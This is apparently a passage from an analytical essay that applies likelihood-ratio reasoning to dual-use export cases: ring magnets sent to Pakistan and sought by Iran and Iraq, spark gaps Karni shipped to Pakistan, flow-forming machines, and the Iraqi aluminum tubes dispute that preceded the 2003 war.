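An analyst has to choose which features to compare before looking for matches. Suppose a centrifuge magnet has 20 measurable features, and an ordinary magnet has a 10% chance of matching each one, independently of the rest. The ordinary magnet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching three features named in advance, but about a 32% chance of matching at least three of the 20. An analyst who checks all 20 and reports only the matches makes an ordinary magnet look rare.

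### Chinese magnets for Pakistan's enrichment laboratory

On February 5, 1996, the Washington Times reported that China had sold ring magnets to Pakistan. Senator Pressler (1996) put the article into the US Senate record in *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan*. The newspaper's intelligence sources said the CIA had told the State Department that 5,000 magnets went to the A. Q. Khan Research Laboratory in Kahuta, the center of Pakistan's enrichment work. Intelligence officials expected the laboratory to use them in the bearings at the top of its centrifuge rotors.

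The government later confirmed most of this, but not the number of magnets. *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2002), a brief for Congress, quotes a January 1997 State Department report that a Chinese entity had transferred "a large number" of ring magnets for Pakistan's enrichment program between late 1994 and mid-1995. The figure of 5,000 and the price of $70,000, or $14 a magnet, come from press accounts of the intelligence. Bill Gertz, the reporter who broke the story, wrote for the Hoover Institution that American intelligence had learned of the deal from an intercepted communication and that the magnets were custom-made.

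The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* that the supplier had made the magnets to fit Pakistan's centrifuge, but described them as fairly low-tech items also used in stereos and windshield wipers. American officials tacitly admitted that Pakistan could make its own.

Much of the inference rests on the buyer, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose that for every order of several thousand ring magnets that Pakistan places for centrifuges, it places 50 for stereos, motors and the like. The odds that a given order is for centrifuges are then 1 to 50. If 90% of centrifuge orders and 1% of the others would fit the Pakistani design, a good fit multiplies the odds by 90, giving a probability of about 64%. The recipient alone is stronger evidence. If half of all centrifuge orders and one in 1,000 of the others would name the enrichment laboratory, the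 recipient multiplies the odds by 500, giving a probability of about 91% even if nobody has measured a magnet. With both facts, the odds are 900 to 1. If the same magnets had gone to a stereo factory in Karachi, the fit would have justified some questions but not the confidence that officials expressed.

The high probability also depends on the intelligence about the recipient being right, and it concerns only what the magnets were for. Analysts already knew that Pakistan had an enrichment program, but they did not know whether it had stopped enriching uranium for weapons, as Pakistani officials were still saying in 1995. Pressler thought the sale disproved this. It was weaker evidence than he claimed, because a laboratory that had stopped making weapons-grade uranium might still run centrifuges for other purposes and need replacement parts.

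The U.S. Senate's *Transfer of Nuclear Technology to Third Countries* (1996) records that Pakistan denied the sale and China did not. Officials in Washington argued mainly about who in Beijing had known. Nearly $10 billion of business in China could lose American government financing under a 1994 law. In late February, Secretary of State Warren Christopher had the Export-Import Bank suspend such financing for a month while he looked for more information. CIA director John Deutch reportedly thought Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and the defense secretary agreed. The Commerce and Treasury departments and the U.S. Trade Representative said there was no solid proof.

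On May 10, 1996, the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions. The law required proof that China had acted "willfully", and Christopher found ample evidence that a state-owned company had sold the magnets but none that senior officials knew. The deal was worth only $70,000, so they plausibly did not know. China promised to help only nuclear facilities under international inspection. The magnets were almost certainly for centrifuges, but sanctions depended on whether senior officials knew about the sale, and the evidence for that was poor.

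### The Iranian inquiry for 100,000 magnets

In February 2013, David Albright, a former IAEA inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, published a request that an Iranian trading company, Jahan Tech Rooyan Pars, had posted on a Chinese commercial website in late 2011. The company wanted 100,000 ring magnets made of barium strontium ferrite, a ceramic. Each IR-1, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, uses two ring magnets, so the institute calculated that the magnets would be enough for 50,000 machines, according to Seed Daily's *Iran sought nuclear parts in China*. The institute concluded that Iran intended to expand its enrichment greatly. Rediff (2013) adds that a European government took part in the technical analysis and that the magnets would have arrived magnetized and ready for use.

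*Iran's Bid to Buy Banned Magnets Stokes Fears about Major Expansion* (Warrick, 2013) reported the finding in the Washington Post and referred to "purchase orders". Yousaf Butt, a nuclear physicist, replied that there were none. In Ramsey's *Q&A on the Iranian Nuclear Crisis with Yousaf Butt*, he points out that the request mentioned no money, delivery dates or letters of credit, and ranks it one step above a Google search. The Post's ombudsman, Patrick Pexton, largely agreed, writing in a letter that the published notes did not seem to support phrases such as "place the order" (reprinted in Butt, 2014, *What is the Quality of Scientific Evidence Against Iran?*).

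Butt is right about this, and it is the strongest reason in the story to doubt the figure of 50,000 centrifuges. A trader can type any number into a web form, and might type a large one to get a low unit price. For illustration, suppose there was a 50% chance that the request came from the enrichment program, a 40% chance that such a request would lead to an order, and an average order of half the quantity first mentioned. The expected number of magnets for centrifuges is then 10,000, enough for 5,000 machines. The specification in the request would still be informative, because a buyer has to describe the magnet accurately to get a useful quote.

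Sources also disagreed about how well the specification fitted the IR-1. The Post said that the dimensions matched to a fraction of a millimeter. Moon of Alabama's *Iran Buys Magnets That DO NOT FIT Its Centrifuges* (2013), an anonymous blog post hostile to Albright, quotes the institute's more careful wording, which said that the inside diameter and thickness were identical, the outside diameter differed by less than half a percent, and the centrifuge would need a minor redesign. The blog says that the allowed error in common engineering practice is often a tenth of that or less. Butt likewise argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, because ceramic is brittle and almost impossible to machine, someone who needs 100,000 critical parts should ask for exactly the right size. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes this argument in *Latest Smoking Gun on Iran's Nuclear Program Just Another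 Misfire*.

One real centrifuge buyer began with a worse match, which weakens this objection. *Ring Magnets* (Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis, 2013), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, describes Pakistan's failed attempt to buy centrifuge magnets from a German firm in 1991. The dimensions the Pakistani side first gave were round numbers, about 1.5 to 2% smaller than the precise ones it sent later, which had tolerances of a few hundredths of a millimeter. This is only one case, and for a different centrifuge, but it suggests that a first inquiry can be rough even when the final order must be precise.

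Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis also note that buyers often ask for parts slightly off the known specification to get around export controls. An analyst who uses this explanation can't treat both an exact match and a near miss as certain under the hidden-program hypothesis. If a program would ask for an exact match 60% of the time and a near miss 20% of the time, a near miss has a probability of 0.2 under that hypothesis, not the combined 0.8.

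The other half of the ratio is how often an ordinary ring magnet comes that close to the IR-1's dimensions. If one ordinary inquiry in 50 would match as well, the near miss has a ratio of 10, and if one in 1,000 would, the ratio is 200. Someone could have estimated this from manufacturers' catalogues, but Albright had withheld the dimensions as sensitive, so readers had to rely on the institute and an unnamed government. Butt argues that the institute's record should make readers cautious, citing a Pakistani reactor whose plutonium capacity the institute had overestimated by a factor of 10 to 25. That record is a good reason to ask an independent engineer to do the count, but we can't infer from it what the count would be.

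Butt is right that ferrite ring magnets have ordinary uses, including loudspeakers, small electric motors, car radiator fans and field telephones. According to *Iran centrifuge magnet story technically questionable* (Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, 2013), loudspeakers have used such magnets for more than half a century. The Post was wrong to call them highly specialized. But Butt's argument is about the item's name and material, while Albright's case rested on its dimensions. A loudspeaker maker might want those dimensions too, but neither side showed how many do.

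Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis tested the magnet strength in the specification, which Albright had accidentally left visible. The company wanted magnets with an energy product, a standard measure of strength, of 3 megagauss-oersteds. Some commentators had wrongly concluded that the Iranian magnets were too weak for centrifuges, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls only magnets of 10 or more. Pakistan's 1991 specification for its own centrifuge magnets was a little over 2. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis claim only that the strength is consistent with a first-generation centrifuge. Failing this test would have ruled out centrifuge use, but passing it should barely raise the odds, since the same strength also suits many ordinary products.

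Butt also notes that Iran can make ceramic magnets and that at least one Iranian company advertises them. This lowers the chance that a secret program would shop abroad, but it also lowers the chance that a loudspeaker factory would, so the ratio changes little. He doubts that a secretive program would describe itself on a public website as "a great factory in south of Iran" and ask openly for 100,000 parts. This counts against the centrifuge explanation, but not heavily, because a trading company that handles many kinds of goods may do all its business that way. In favor of the centrifuge explanation, Canada had sanctioned the company in 2012 for supporting sensitive nuclear activities, without saying publicly what the company had done. The company's identity may be the best evidence in the case, but nobody outside the Canadian government can judge how strong it is.

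The institute's report linked the request to a small shop in Chennai, India, but the shop is not useful evidence for either side. Its owner told the Times of India that he sold magnets for loudspeakers, medical equipment and fridges. Butt thought it an unlikely source for centrifuge parts, but nothing showed that the shop had ever dealt with the Iranian company.

Even a proven order for IR-1 magnets would have been weak evidence of a hidden plant. Iran was already running these centrifuges under IAEA inspection, and Butt notes that enrichment under inspection is legal however many machines are used. Importing the magnets would have broken a UN ban, but an analyst would still have had to work out whether Iran wanted them for the plants inspectors visited or for one they didn't know about.

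### Iraq's magnet production line

Iraq had no lawful enrichment program, so if inspectors had found it making centrifuge magnets, they would have found a hidden program. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, calls Iraq the only country forbidden to possess the materials for a bomb. A 1991 Security Council resolution also made it promise not to acquire the means of making them.

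On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraqi officials had negotiated with firms in Romania, India, Russia and Slovenia in 1999 and 2000 to buy a plant for making magnets. He said Iraq wanted magnets of 20 to 30 grams, the same weight as those in its centrifuges before the 1991 Gulf War. He linked this to the aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to import, which the next section examines.

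Weight is a poor specification because magnets of many shapes, sizes and materials weigh between 20 and 30 grams, including some that could never hold up a rotor. A centrifuge designer would care about the diameters, thickness and strength, and Powell gave none of these. A production line is less specific than a magnet because its owner can usually change what it makes.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Council on March 7 that Iraq had bought strong magnets for various purposes since 1998 and had declared twelve designs. His inspectors had confirmed that earlier purchases went into missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones. After visiting factories, reading engineering drawings and testing samples, IAEA centrifuge experts concluded that none of the declared magnets could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing. Iraq had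 signed a contract in June 2001 for a magnet production line to be installed in 2003, but nothing had arrived, and documents and interviews indicated that the contract would not go ahead. The experts thought it made economic sense for Iraq to make its own magnets instead of importing them.

The last finding matters most for the likelihood ratio, because a country that already uses many magnets has a good reason to buy a production line with or without a secret enrichment program. The ratio for the line is therefore not far above 1. But ElBaradei cautioned that Iraq probably still had the expertise to make centrifuge magnets, and said the agency would keep watching the equipment that could make them. The inspectors had checked the magnets that Iraq declared, but a working line might later have produced others.

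### Two hundred spark gaps for one hospital

A triggered spark gap is a switch that releases a powerful, precisely timed electrical pulse. Hospitals use these switches in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also be used to set off the explosives in a nuclear weapon. In the summer of 2003, Asher Karni, an Israeli businessman in Cape Town, tried to buy 200 of them for a customer in Pakistan.

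*The Middleman* (Mother Jones, 2005) reconstructs the deal from court papers. On June 11, a subsidiary of the American manufacturer, PerkinElmer, told Karni that he would need a US export licence. He declined the job the next day. The customer, Humayun Khan, an Islamabad supplier to Pakistan's military, asked him to find another source and offered end-user information for what he called a genuine medical need. Karni agreed nine hours later. He ordered the spark gaps through a company in New Jersey, and his office named Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto as the end user, although none of the correspondence showed that the hospital wanted them.

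The claim that spark gaps are for hospital use can be checked against the number ordered. Even the largest hospital would need only about six, according to experts cited in DefenceTalk. The article doesn't name them, but the figure is plausible because, according to Mother Jones, each spark gap can fire hundreds of thousands of times in a lithotripter. When Iraqi hospitals requested small numbers in the 1990s, they had to return each used spark gap to get a new one, and the IAEA confirmed that every one was being used properly. At six per hospital, 200 spark gaps would equip 33 of the largest hospitals.

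The quantity is damning mainly because Karni's office had falsely named a single hospital as the customer, and it would have been far less so if the office had named no one. A medical distributor for a whole region, or a company that builds lithotripters, might reasonably order 200. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all buyers for a weapons program would want 200 or more, while 5% of distributors' orders and one in 2,000 orders for a single hospital are that large. The quantity then has a likelihood ratio of 10 if the stated customer is a distributor and 1,000 if it is one hospital.

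The lie about the hospital is also stronger evidence than most lies in the export trade. As the Iraqi case shows, a real hospital could get a few devices legally even in a country under sanctions, so an honest medical buyer in Pakistan had little reason to invent a South African hospital. Mother Jones reports that the US government would almost certainly have refused a licence for 200 of the devices. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of oscilloscopes ... and proliferation risks* reports that Khan had also asked for the type whose export the US government controls.

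An anonymous informant in South Africa had been forwarding Karni's plans to US officials. At the officials' request, PerkinElmer disabled the first 66 devices before shipping them, as Fox News reports in *Arrest Ties Pakistan to Nuke Black Market*. Karni repackaged them and sent them to Pakistan through Dubai. He later pleaded guilty. Soon after his arrest, Dawn relayed another newspaper's report, in which an unnamed official said investigators knew the devices had gone to Pakistan but not where they had ended up. The case was evidence that Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, or someone else with a use for detonator switches, was buying abroad. It could not reveal a hidden program, because Pakistan had already tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

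The type matters as much for spark gaps as it does for magnets. *Spark Gaps and Accessories*, from the manufacturer Teledyne e2v, lists lightning and surge protection among the common uses of spark gaps in general, so a customs entry for "spark gaps" with no further detail might refer to parts for an electrical substation.

A related argument about Iran shows why an analyst has to count ordinary buyers in the country concerned. In 2011, the IAEA said that exploding bridgewire detonators, which fire very precisely, had limited civilian and conventional military uses. Butt replies with a manufacturer's list of uses that includes oil wells, hard-rock mining, seismic surveys and the welding of pipes with explosives. He adds that two Iranian researchers presented work on such detonators at conferences in 2005. An oil-producing country is much more likely to want these detonators for ordinary reasons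 than a country with no oil wells or mines. The same purchase therefore has a lower ratio in Iran than in, say, Singapore.

### Flow-forming machines and the metal that goes into them

A flow-forming machine presses rollers against a short, thick metal cylinder as it turns on a shaped core called a mandrel. The wall gets thinner and the cylinder gets longer, forming the thin, strong, seamless tube that both rocket motors and centrifuge rotors need.

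The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list controls flow-forming machines that have three or more rollers and can take computer control, whatever the owner means to make. It separately controls mandrels designed to form centrifuge rotors with an inside diameter between 75 and 400 millimeters. A mandrel is closer to the final product, so it is a better clue than the machine. It is still imperfect, because the very common 122-millimeter artillery rocket falls in the same size range.

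Iraq bought flow-forming machines in the late 1980s from H&H Metallform, a small German company. Rockets were a believable reason for the purchase, because Iraq had been at war with Iran until 1988 and was making artillery rockets. But Iraq was also secretly trying to enrich uranium. Davis and Kay's *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that after the 1991 war, UN inspectors found a bomb program that had employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and had obtained European centrifuge technology.

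An outsider who saw only Iraq's flow-forming machines in 1989 could not have learned much about its intentions. Suppose that a country with a rocket industry buys such machines with probability 0.7 if it also has a hidden enrichment program and 0.6 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which raises a 5% prior probability of a hidden program to about 6%. The machines mattered much more for estimating how long Iraq would need to make rotors if it decided to. An analyst should report that time estimate separately from the probability of a program, since a government may want to respond to a shorter timetable even when the probability has barely changed.

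The metal is stronger evidence of intent than the machines. Maraging steel is an extremely strong alloy that suits fast-spinning rotors, and Iraq acquired roughly 100 tonnes of it. If countries with a program and a rocket industry would buy it for their machines 40% of the time, and countries with only a rocket industry 2% of the time, the steel has a likelihood ratio of 20. The steel and the machines together have a ratio of about 23, which raises the 5% prior to 55%. The steel is not conclusive, because some rocket motors also use it. An analyst would want to know its grade, the size of the pieces, and what tubes the machines made.

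Contact with experts can also reveal more than equipment. H&H Metallform put Iraqi officials in touch with German engineers who had worked on centrifuges. A rocket factory has little use for centrifuge advice, so this contact was probably stronger evidence of a centrifuge program than any of the machines, though it would not have appeared in a customs record.

A country with its own flow-forming machines doesn't need to order finished rotor tubes, so the machine purchase, though weak evidence, may be the last clear trace of its rotor work in trade data. The same would have been true of Iraq's magnet production line.

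### Illustrative ratios at three levels

The table applies the steps to three items, using illustrative chances that a country makes such a purchase over ten years with and without a hidden program. For spark gaps, the hidden program is secret warhead work, and for the other two items, it is secret enrichment. The flow-forming rows assume that the country has a rocket industry in either case. The last column starts from a 5% prior.

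| Purchase | With a program | Without one | Ratio | Chance of a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring magnets of any kind | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 | 5% |
| Magnets that fit a known centrifuge | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 34% |
| The same, in thousands, for a buyer with no ordinary use for them | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 500 | 96% |
| Triggered spark gaps of any kind | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 7% |
| The export-controlled type | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 12% |
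| The same, 200 for one hospital | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 200 | 91% |
| A flow-forming machine | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6% |
| A machine with mandrels in the rotor size range | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 17% |
| The same, with tonnes of maraging steel, for a company that makes no rockets | 0.15 | 0.003 | 50 | 72% |

The specification of a ring magnet is strong evidence of a hidden weapons program. It is weak evidence for spark gaps and flow-forming machines, because hospitals buy the controlled type of spark gap and rocket makers buy mandrels of the same size. For those two items, nearly all the evidence comes from the quantity ordered and the identity of the buyer.

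The ratios are for confirmed purchases, so a web inquiry or an unconfirmed report would count for much less. The smallest numbers in the "without" column are too low for trade records to confirm, so they have to come from knowledge of the buyer and the part's other uses.

The "with" column also shows that, at the most detailed level, only 10 to 15% of the hidden programs in the table would ever place such an order, so an analyst who waited for one before raising the alarm would miss most of them.

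## Testing the innocent explanation: the Iraqi aluminum tubes

Before the 2003 war, Iraq tried to import aluminum tubes that, like its flow-forming machines, could have served either a centrifuge program or a rocket factory. American agencies argued for almost two years about which of the two had ordered them, and the tubes became part of the public case for war.

In December 2000, the agencies still judged that Iraq had not taken major steps to restart its nuclear program, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 presidential commission report on the failure of prewar intelligence. The New York Times described a similar consensus that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons but that sanctions and inspections seemed to have contained him.

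### From the order to the war

In 2000, Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, which ran the country's arms production, set out to buy 60,000 tubes. Albright (2003) traced the deal in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* through interviews with several people who handled it. A Baghdad trader received about $15 a tube, or $900,000 in all, and passed the job to a trading company in Jordan. Its owner, Bashir Ibrahim, made a deal with an Australian dealer, who gave the work to a factory in southern China.

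The specification called for 7075-T6, a very strong, heat-treated aluminum alloy. Each tube was to be 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with a wall 3.3 millimeters thick and an anodized finish, which is a protective oxide coating.

The factory shipped about 2,000 tubes from Hong Kong in May 2001. The United States objected, the Chinese government asked the factory to stop, and Jordan seized the container when it arrived. Ibrahim had told the dealer that the tubes would become flanges and pulleys for cars in Canada. A letter from a Canadian firm supported his account, but the man who had signed it turned out to be Ibrahim.

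The lie is weak evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. Security Council resolutions banned Iraq from importing such tubes outside UN channels for any purpose, so a buyer for a rocket factory would also have had to lie. The likelihood ratio of the lie is therefore close to 1.

By the time of the seizure, the CIA was convinced the tubes were centrifuge rotors. The main advocate of this view was an analyst the press called "Joe", who had worked on American centrifuges at the Oak Ridge laboratory. In July 2001 he presented his case to the IAEA in Vienna, where experts who had built and run aluminum centrifuges in Europe in the 1970s told him his analysis was flawed. Specialists at the Energy Department, whose laboratories had developed American centrifuges, also disagreed. Much of this account comes from Albright's conversations with critics of the CIA, but the official inquiries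 confirm the main disagreement.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) sided with the CIA. The Military Intelligence Digest's *Iraq* (2001), a secret DIA analysis dated November 30, estimated that Iraq could build a cascade from the tubes in five to seven years. The dispute stayed inside the government until September 2002, when officials described the tubes to reporters. On September 8, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were really suited only to centrifuge programs.

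In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment for the president and Congress. Most of them called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its enrichment program. They disagreed on two separate points:

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear program? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, DIA and most others | Yes | Yes |
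| Energy Department | Probably not | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Probably not | No compelling case for it |

The public did not see the extent of this split before the war. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, points out that the published version mentioned only that some "specialists" disagreed about the tubes. Excerpts that the government released in July 2003 showed that entire agencies had dissented.

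On February 5, 2003, Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had tried to get the tubes from 11 countries and that most American experts thought they were for centrifuges. He said the tubes had much tighter tolerances (smaller permitted errors in their dimensions) than comparable American rockets. He also asked why Iraq would keep refining the tubes if they were for rockets that would soon blow apart. He did not mention that Iraq was already making a rocket from identical tubes.

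Mohamed ElBaradei told the Council on January 27 that the tubes appeared consistent with copying a rocket and were not directly suitable for centrifuges. By March 7, less than two weeks before the invasion, his inspectors had read design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and had interviewed Iraqi engineers. They found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. Centrifuge manufacturing experts from four countries thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have redesigned the tubes for a working centrifuge. CIA analysts rejected these findings, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006).

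After the war, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons programs. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and that rocket production best explained the tubes. It found no evidence of a design for a centrifuge with an 81-millimeter aluminum rotor. Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of Iraq's centrifuge program, handed over designs and parts that he had hidden since 1991. They were for better centrifuges, and he said he would never have chosen aluminum rotors because he would have needed too many.

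### What the features of the tubes pointed to

Iraq's rocket was a copy of the Medusa, an Italian air-to-ground rocket, adapted for launch from the ground. The table compares the tubes with that rocket and with several centrifuge rotors, using Albright's figures in millimeters. Zippe-type machines are an early and fairly simple kind of centrifuge.

| | Length | Diameter | Wall | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
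| Tubes ordered from 2000 | 900 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Tubes Iraq bought in the 1980s | 900, cut to 868 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Medusa rocket | 868 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Zippe-type rotors of the 1950s | 280 to under 500 | 70 to 100 | 1 | Aluminum |
| Iraq's carbon-fiber rotor, before 1991 | 614 | about 146 (inner) | 1 | Carbon fiber |

The CIA and DIA thought such a strong **alloy** suggested a nuclear use. Joe reportedly called it excessively strong for a rocket. The Energy Department replied that many rocket motors use high-strength aluminum, and Pentagon rocket engineers later told the commission that Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had made rockets from this alloy. The United States uses it in the Hydra 70. Engineers copying the Medusa would almost certainly have kept its alloy, so the probability of this feature in a rocket order is close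 to 1.

The **length and diameter** of the tubes did not fit a centrifuge well. Oak Ridge found that a rotor of this width could enrich uranium, but that Iraq's best prewar prototype had four to five times the capacity. A rotor 81 millimeters wide would also have to be shorter than about 400 millimeters, so the buyer would have had to cut the tubes. CIA analysts answered that Iraq would build what it could, and that aluminum centrifuges were the only kind it had made without much foreign help. This plausibly explains why a centrifuge program might settle for these tubes. But the rocket program needed exactly these dimensions, so the probability of seeing them in a rocket order is again close to 1.

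Both sides cited the thickness of the tubes' walls as evidence. The CIA compared the tubes with the aluminum rotor of an older Iraqi centrifuge, which had a wall more than 3 millimeters thick. The Energy Department objected that nobody had ever enriched uranium successfully with that type of machine, and that the tubes' walls were too thick for a Zippe-type rotor. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, said the walls were too thick for a rocket, but this was wrong, since Iraq's own rocket had walls of the same thickness. The center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the rocket's dimensions, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001.

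The tolerances are the best evidence for the CIA's side. The DIA analysts considered a wall tolerance of 0.1 millimeters along a 900-millimeter tube excessive for a rocket. The Energy Department agreed that the tolerances seemed excessive for rockets but found them odd for centrifuges too. They were looser than those Iraq had used for its earlier centrifuges, and a centrifuge builder would have had to machine the tubes heavily, wasting the precision he had paid for.

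IAEA inspectors later found the Iraqi engineer who had set the tolerances. He wanted to make the rockets more accurate and to stop them from jamming in the launcher, because jamming had already caused one to blow up. Powell's claim that the tubes had become steadily more precise was also partly wrong. In the order seized in Jordan, the wall tolerance was ten times tighter than in the 1980s, but in later orders it was only five times tighter.

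The engineer's explanation does not fully account for the tight tolerances. The Survey Group noted that the rocket factory had often used tubes below this standard, and that shortly before the war it accepted lower-quality tubes made in Iraq. The group thought that engineers who feared their superiors had tightened the specifications partly to look effective. Few analysts abroad could have predicted this. For illustration, suppose one rocket order in five would ask for such tolerances.

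The DIA analysts thought the anodized finish would protect a rotor against uranium hexafluoride. The Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), a secret note dated September 13, argued that bare aluminum already resists the gas and that anodizing would only add uncertainty to a centrifuge design. In rockets, the coating is standard because it keeps aluminum parts from binding as they slide past each other at launch. The sample tubes also reportedly had the coating on the outside, while the gas in a centrifuge is on the inside.

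The tubes Iraq bought in the 1980s had no such coating, so adding one was a change. Inspectors learned the reason only after they returned to Iraq. Iraq had stored the old tubes outdoors, where they corroded. It could salvage fewer than 20,000 of 160,000, so its factory would probably have wanted a coating on the new ones.

The CIA took the quantity as a sign that Iraq was planning a huge enrichment plant. The Energy Department calculated that one weapon a year would take 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this kind, and that the tubes Iraq wanted would make 100,000 to 150,000, more than any country pursuing the bomb had ever run. The rocket factory made about 10,000 rockets a year, so 60,000 tubes would last it six years. That is a large supply, but less than half of what Iraq had bought in the 1980s.

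The 2002 estimate called the price, up to $17.50 a tube, high and took it as a sign of priority. But an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes without the tight tolerances, and Ibrahim said that Russian companies had wanted up to $37. An ordinary price like this is about equally likely whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.

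In January 2003 the CIA gave senior officials a checklist that rated the tubes as suitable for a centrifuge in all eight categories and for a rocket in only two. The low rocket score is hard to reconcile with Iraq's own rocket, which matched the tubes in length, diameter, wall thickness and alloy. Even an accurate checklist would have shown only which uses the tubes were consistent with. Albright reports that Joe's briefing to the IAEA that month included a table comparing the tubes with old centrifuges but not with the rocket.

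### The tubes that Iraq had already declared

In 1996, IAEA inspectors counted 66,437 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions at the Nassr factory north of Baghdad. Iraq had declared both the tubes and the 81-millimeter rocket to the UN, and the inspectors reportedly concluded that the factory was making the rocket.

Iraq's declaration is the most important fact in the case because it shows that Iraq had a use for exactly these tubes and had bought them in bulk before. It came four years before the new order, so Iraq can't have invented the rocket to explain the seizure. An analyst who knew about the declaration needed to estimate how often Iraq's rocket program would need more tubes.

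The factory's stock of 66,000 tubes was a reason to doubt that Iraq wanted 60,000 more for either rockets or centrifuges. An analyst in 2001, who could not know how badly the old tubes had corroded, might reasonably have thought the factory had enough for its rockets. But if such tubes made acceptable rotors, a secret centrifuge program could have started with the ones Iraq already had, especially since inspectors had left in 1998. The IAEA later found no evidence that Iraq had diverted any of them.

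### How much depended on one number

The dispute can be reduced to two probabilities, both illustrative here. Suppose that a hidden centrifuge program would prompt such an order with probability 0.2, and that the rocket program would prompt one with probability 0.6, independently of each other. If Iraq has a centrifuge program, the chance of an order is:

1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.68

The probability of the tube order is 0.68 with a centrifuge program and 0.6 without one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1, which raises a prior of 20% to about 22%. The order is very weak evidence of a hidden program because the rocket factory would probably have placed it anyway.

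Now suppose the rocket program would prompt such an order with a probability of only 0.02. The order then has a probability of 0.216 with a centrifuge program and 0.02 without one. The ratio is 10.8, which raises the probability of a centrifuge program from the same 20% prior to about 73%, although the assumptions about centrifuges have not changed.

An analyst could arrive at the lower figure of about 24% by assuming that tolerances this tight appear in one order in five for either use. If instead every centrifuge order would have them but only one rocket order in 30 would, the chance of a rocket order with these tolerances falls from 0.6 to 0.02. The CIA and the Energy Department could therefore agree on almost every measurement and still reach very different estimates.

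The table keeps the chance of a centrifuge order at 0.2 and varies the other number and the prior.

| Chance of a rocket order | Likelihood ratio | From a 5% prior | From a 20% prior | From a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 6% | 22% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 9% | 31% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 13% | 41% | 74% |
| 0.02 | 10.8 | 36% | 73% | 92% |

With a 20% prior, the chance of a rocket order must be below about 0.06 for the order to make a hidden program more likely than not. An analyst who accepted the objection about the existing stock and put that chance at 0.2 would still be well above the threshold.

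The probability that a centrifuge program would place such an order matters much less when the rocket explanation is good. Even if that probability were 1, perhaps because the program could hide its order among the rocket factory's purchases, the ratio would be 1/0.6, and the 20% prior would rise only to 29%. This also limits what the CIA could have learned from its most expensive tests, in which contractors spun the tubes to see whether they could survive as rotors. The contractors reported 60,000 revolutions per minute in the first test and, after a disputed correction, 90,000 in another. The Energy Department did not accept the corrected results, but even a perfect result would have shown only that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, which every agency already accepted.

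Checking the rocket would have taken fewer resources and been far more useful. A CIA officer proposed getting the Medusa's exact specifications, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. In the illustrative numbers, finding that the rocket needed exactly these tubes could have lowered the estimate from 73% to about 22%.

Under the same model, the Energy Department could consistently doubt the tubes and still believe in the program. With the 0.6 figure and a 20% prior, the chance that a centrifuge program placed such an order is only about 6%, but the chance that a program exists is 22%. The department's mistake was to rely on other, very thin evidence, including reports of uranium purchases in Niger that turned out to be based on forged documents.

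### Why the agencies got it wrong

Levi (2004) observed in *Technical Difficulties* that, by mid-2004, some critics blamed the CIA for turning suspicion into certainty, while others blamed the White House for exaggerating what it was told. Later accounts also blame the way the agencies voted and Iraq's history, which made a hidden program easy to believe in.

The WMD Commission mostly blamed neglect of the rocket explanation. Analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge and gave little weight to evidence that the tubes suited a rocket better. This neglect explains the error in the most important number. It also fits details such as the rejected request for the Medusa's specifications and the rocket experts who did not know Iraq's rocket. The commission considered the question largely technical and the relevant facts either known to the agencies or within their reach.

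The commission's explanation does not account for how a mistake by a few analysts became the view of most agencies. According to Albright, roughly ten agencies each had one vote on the estimate, and few of them had centrifuge expertise. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyses satellite images both sided with the CIA. An official told Albright that nobody asked the government's standing committee of nuclear experts to evaluate the tubes.

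The votes were not fully independent either, because the CIA had gained confidence from the Army center's mistaken opinion that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets. But voting can't explain how the mistake began, because the CIA had reached its conclusion more than a year before the estimate.

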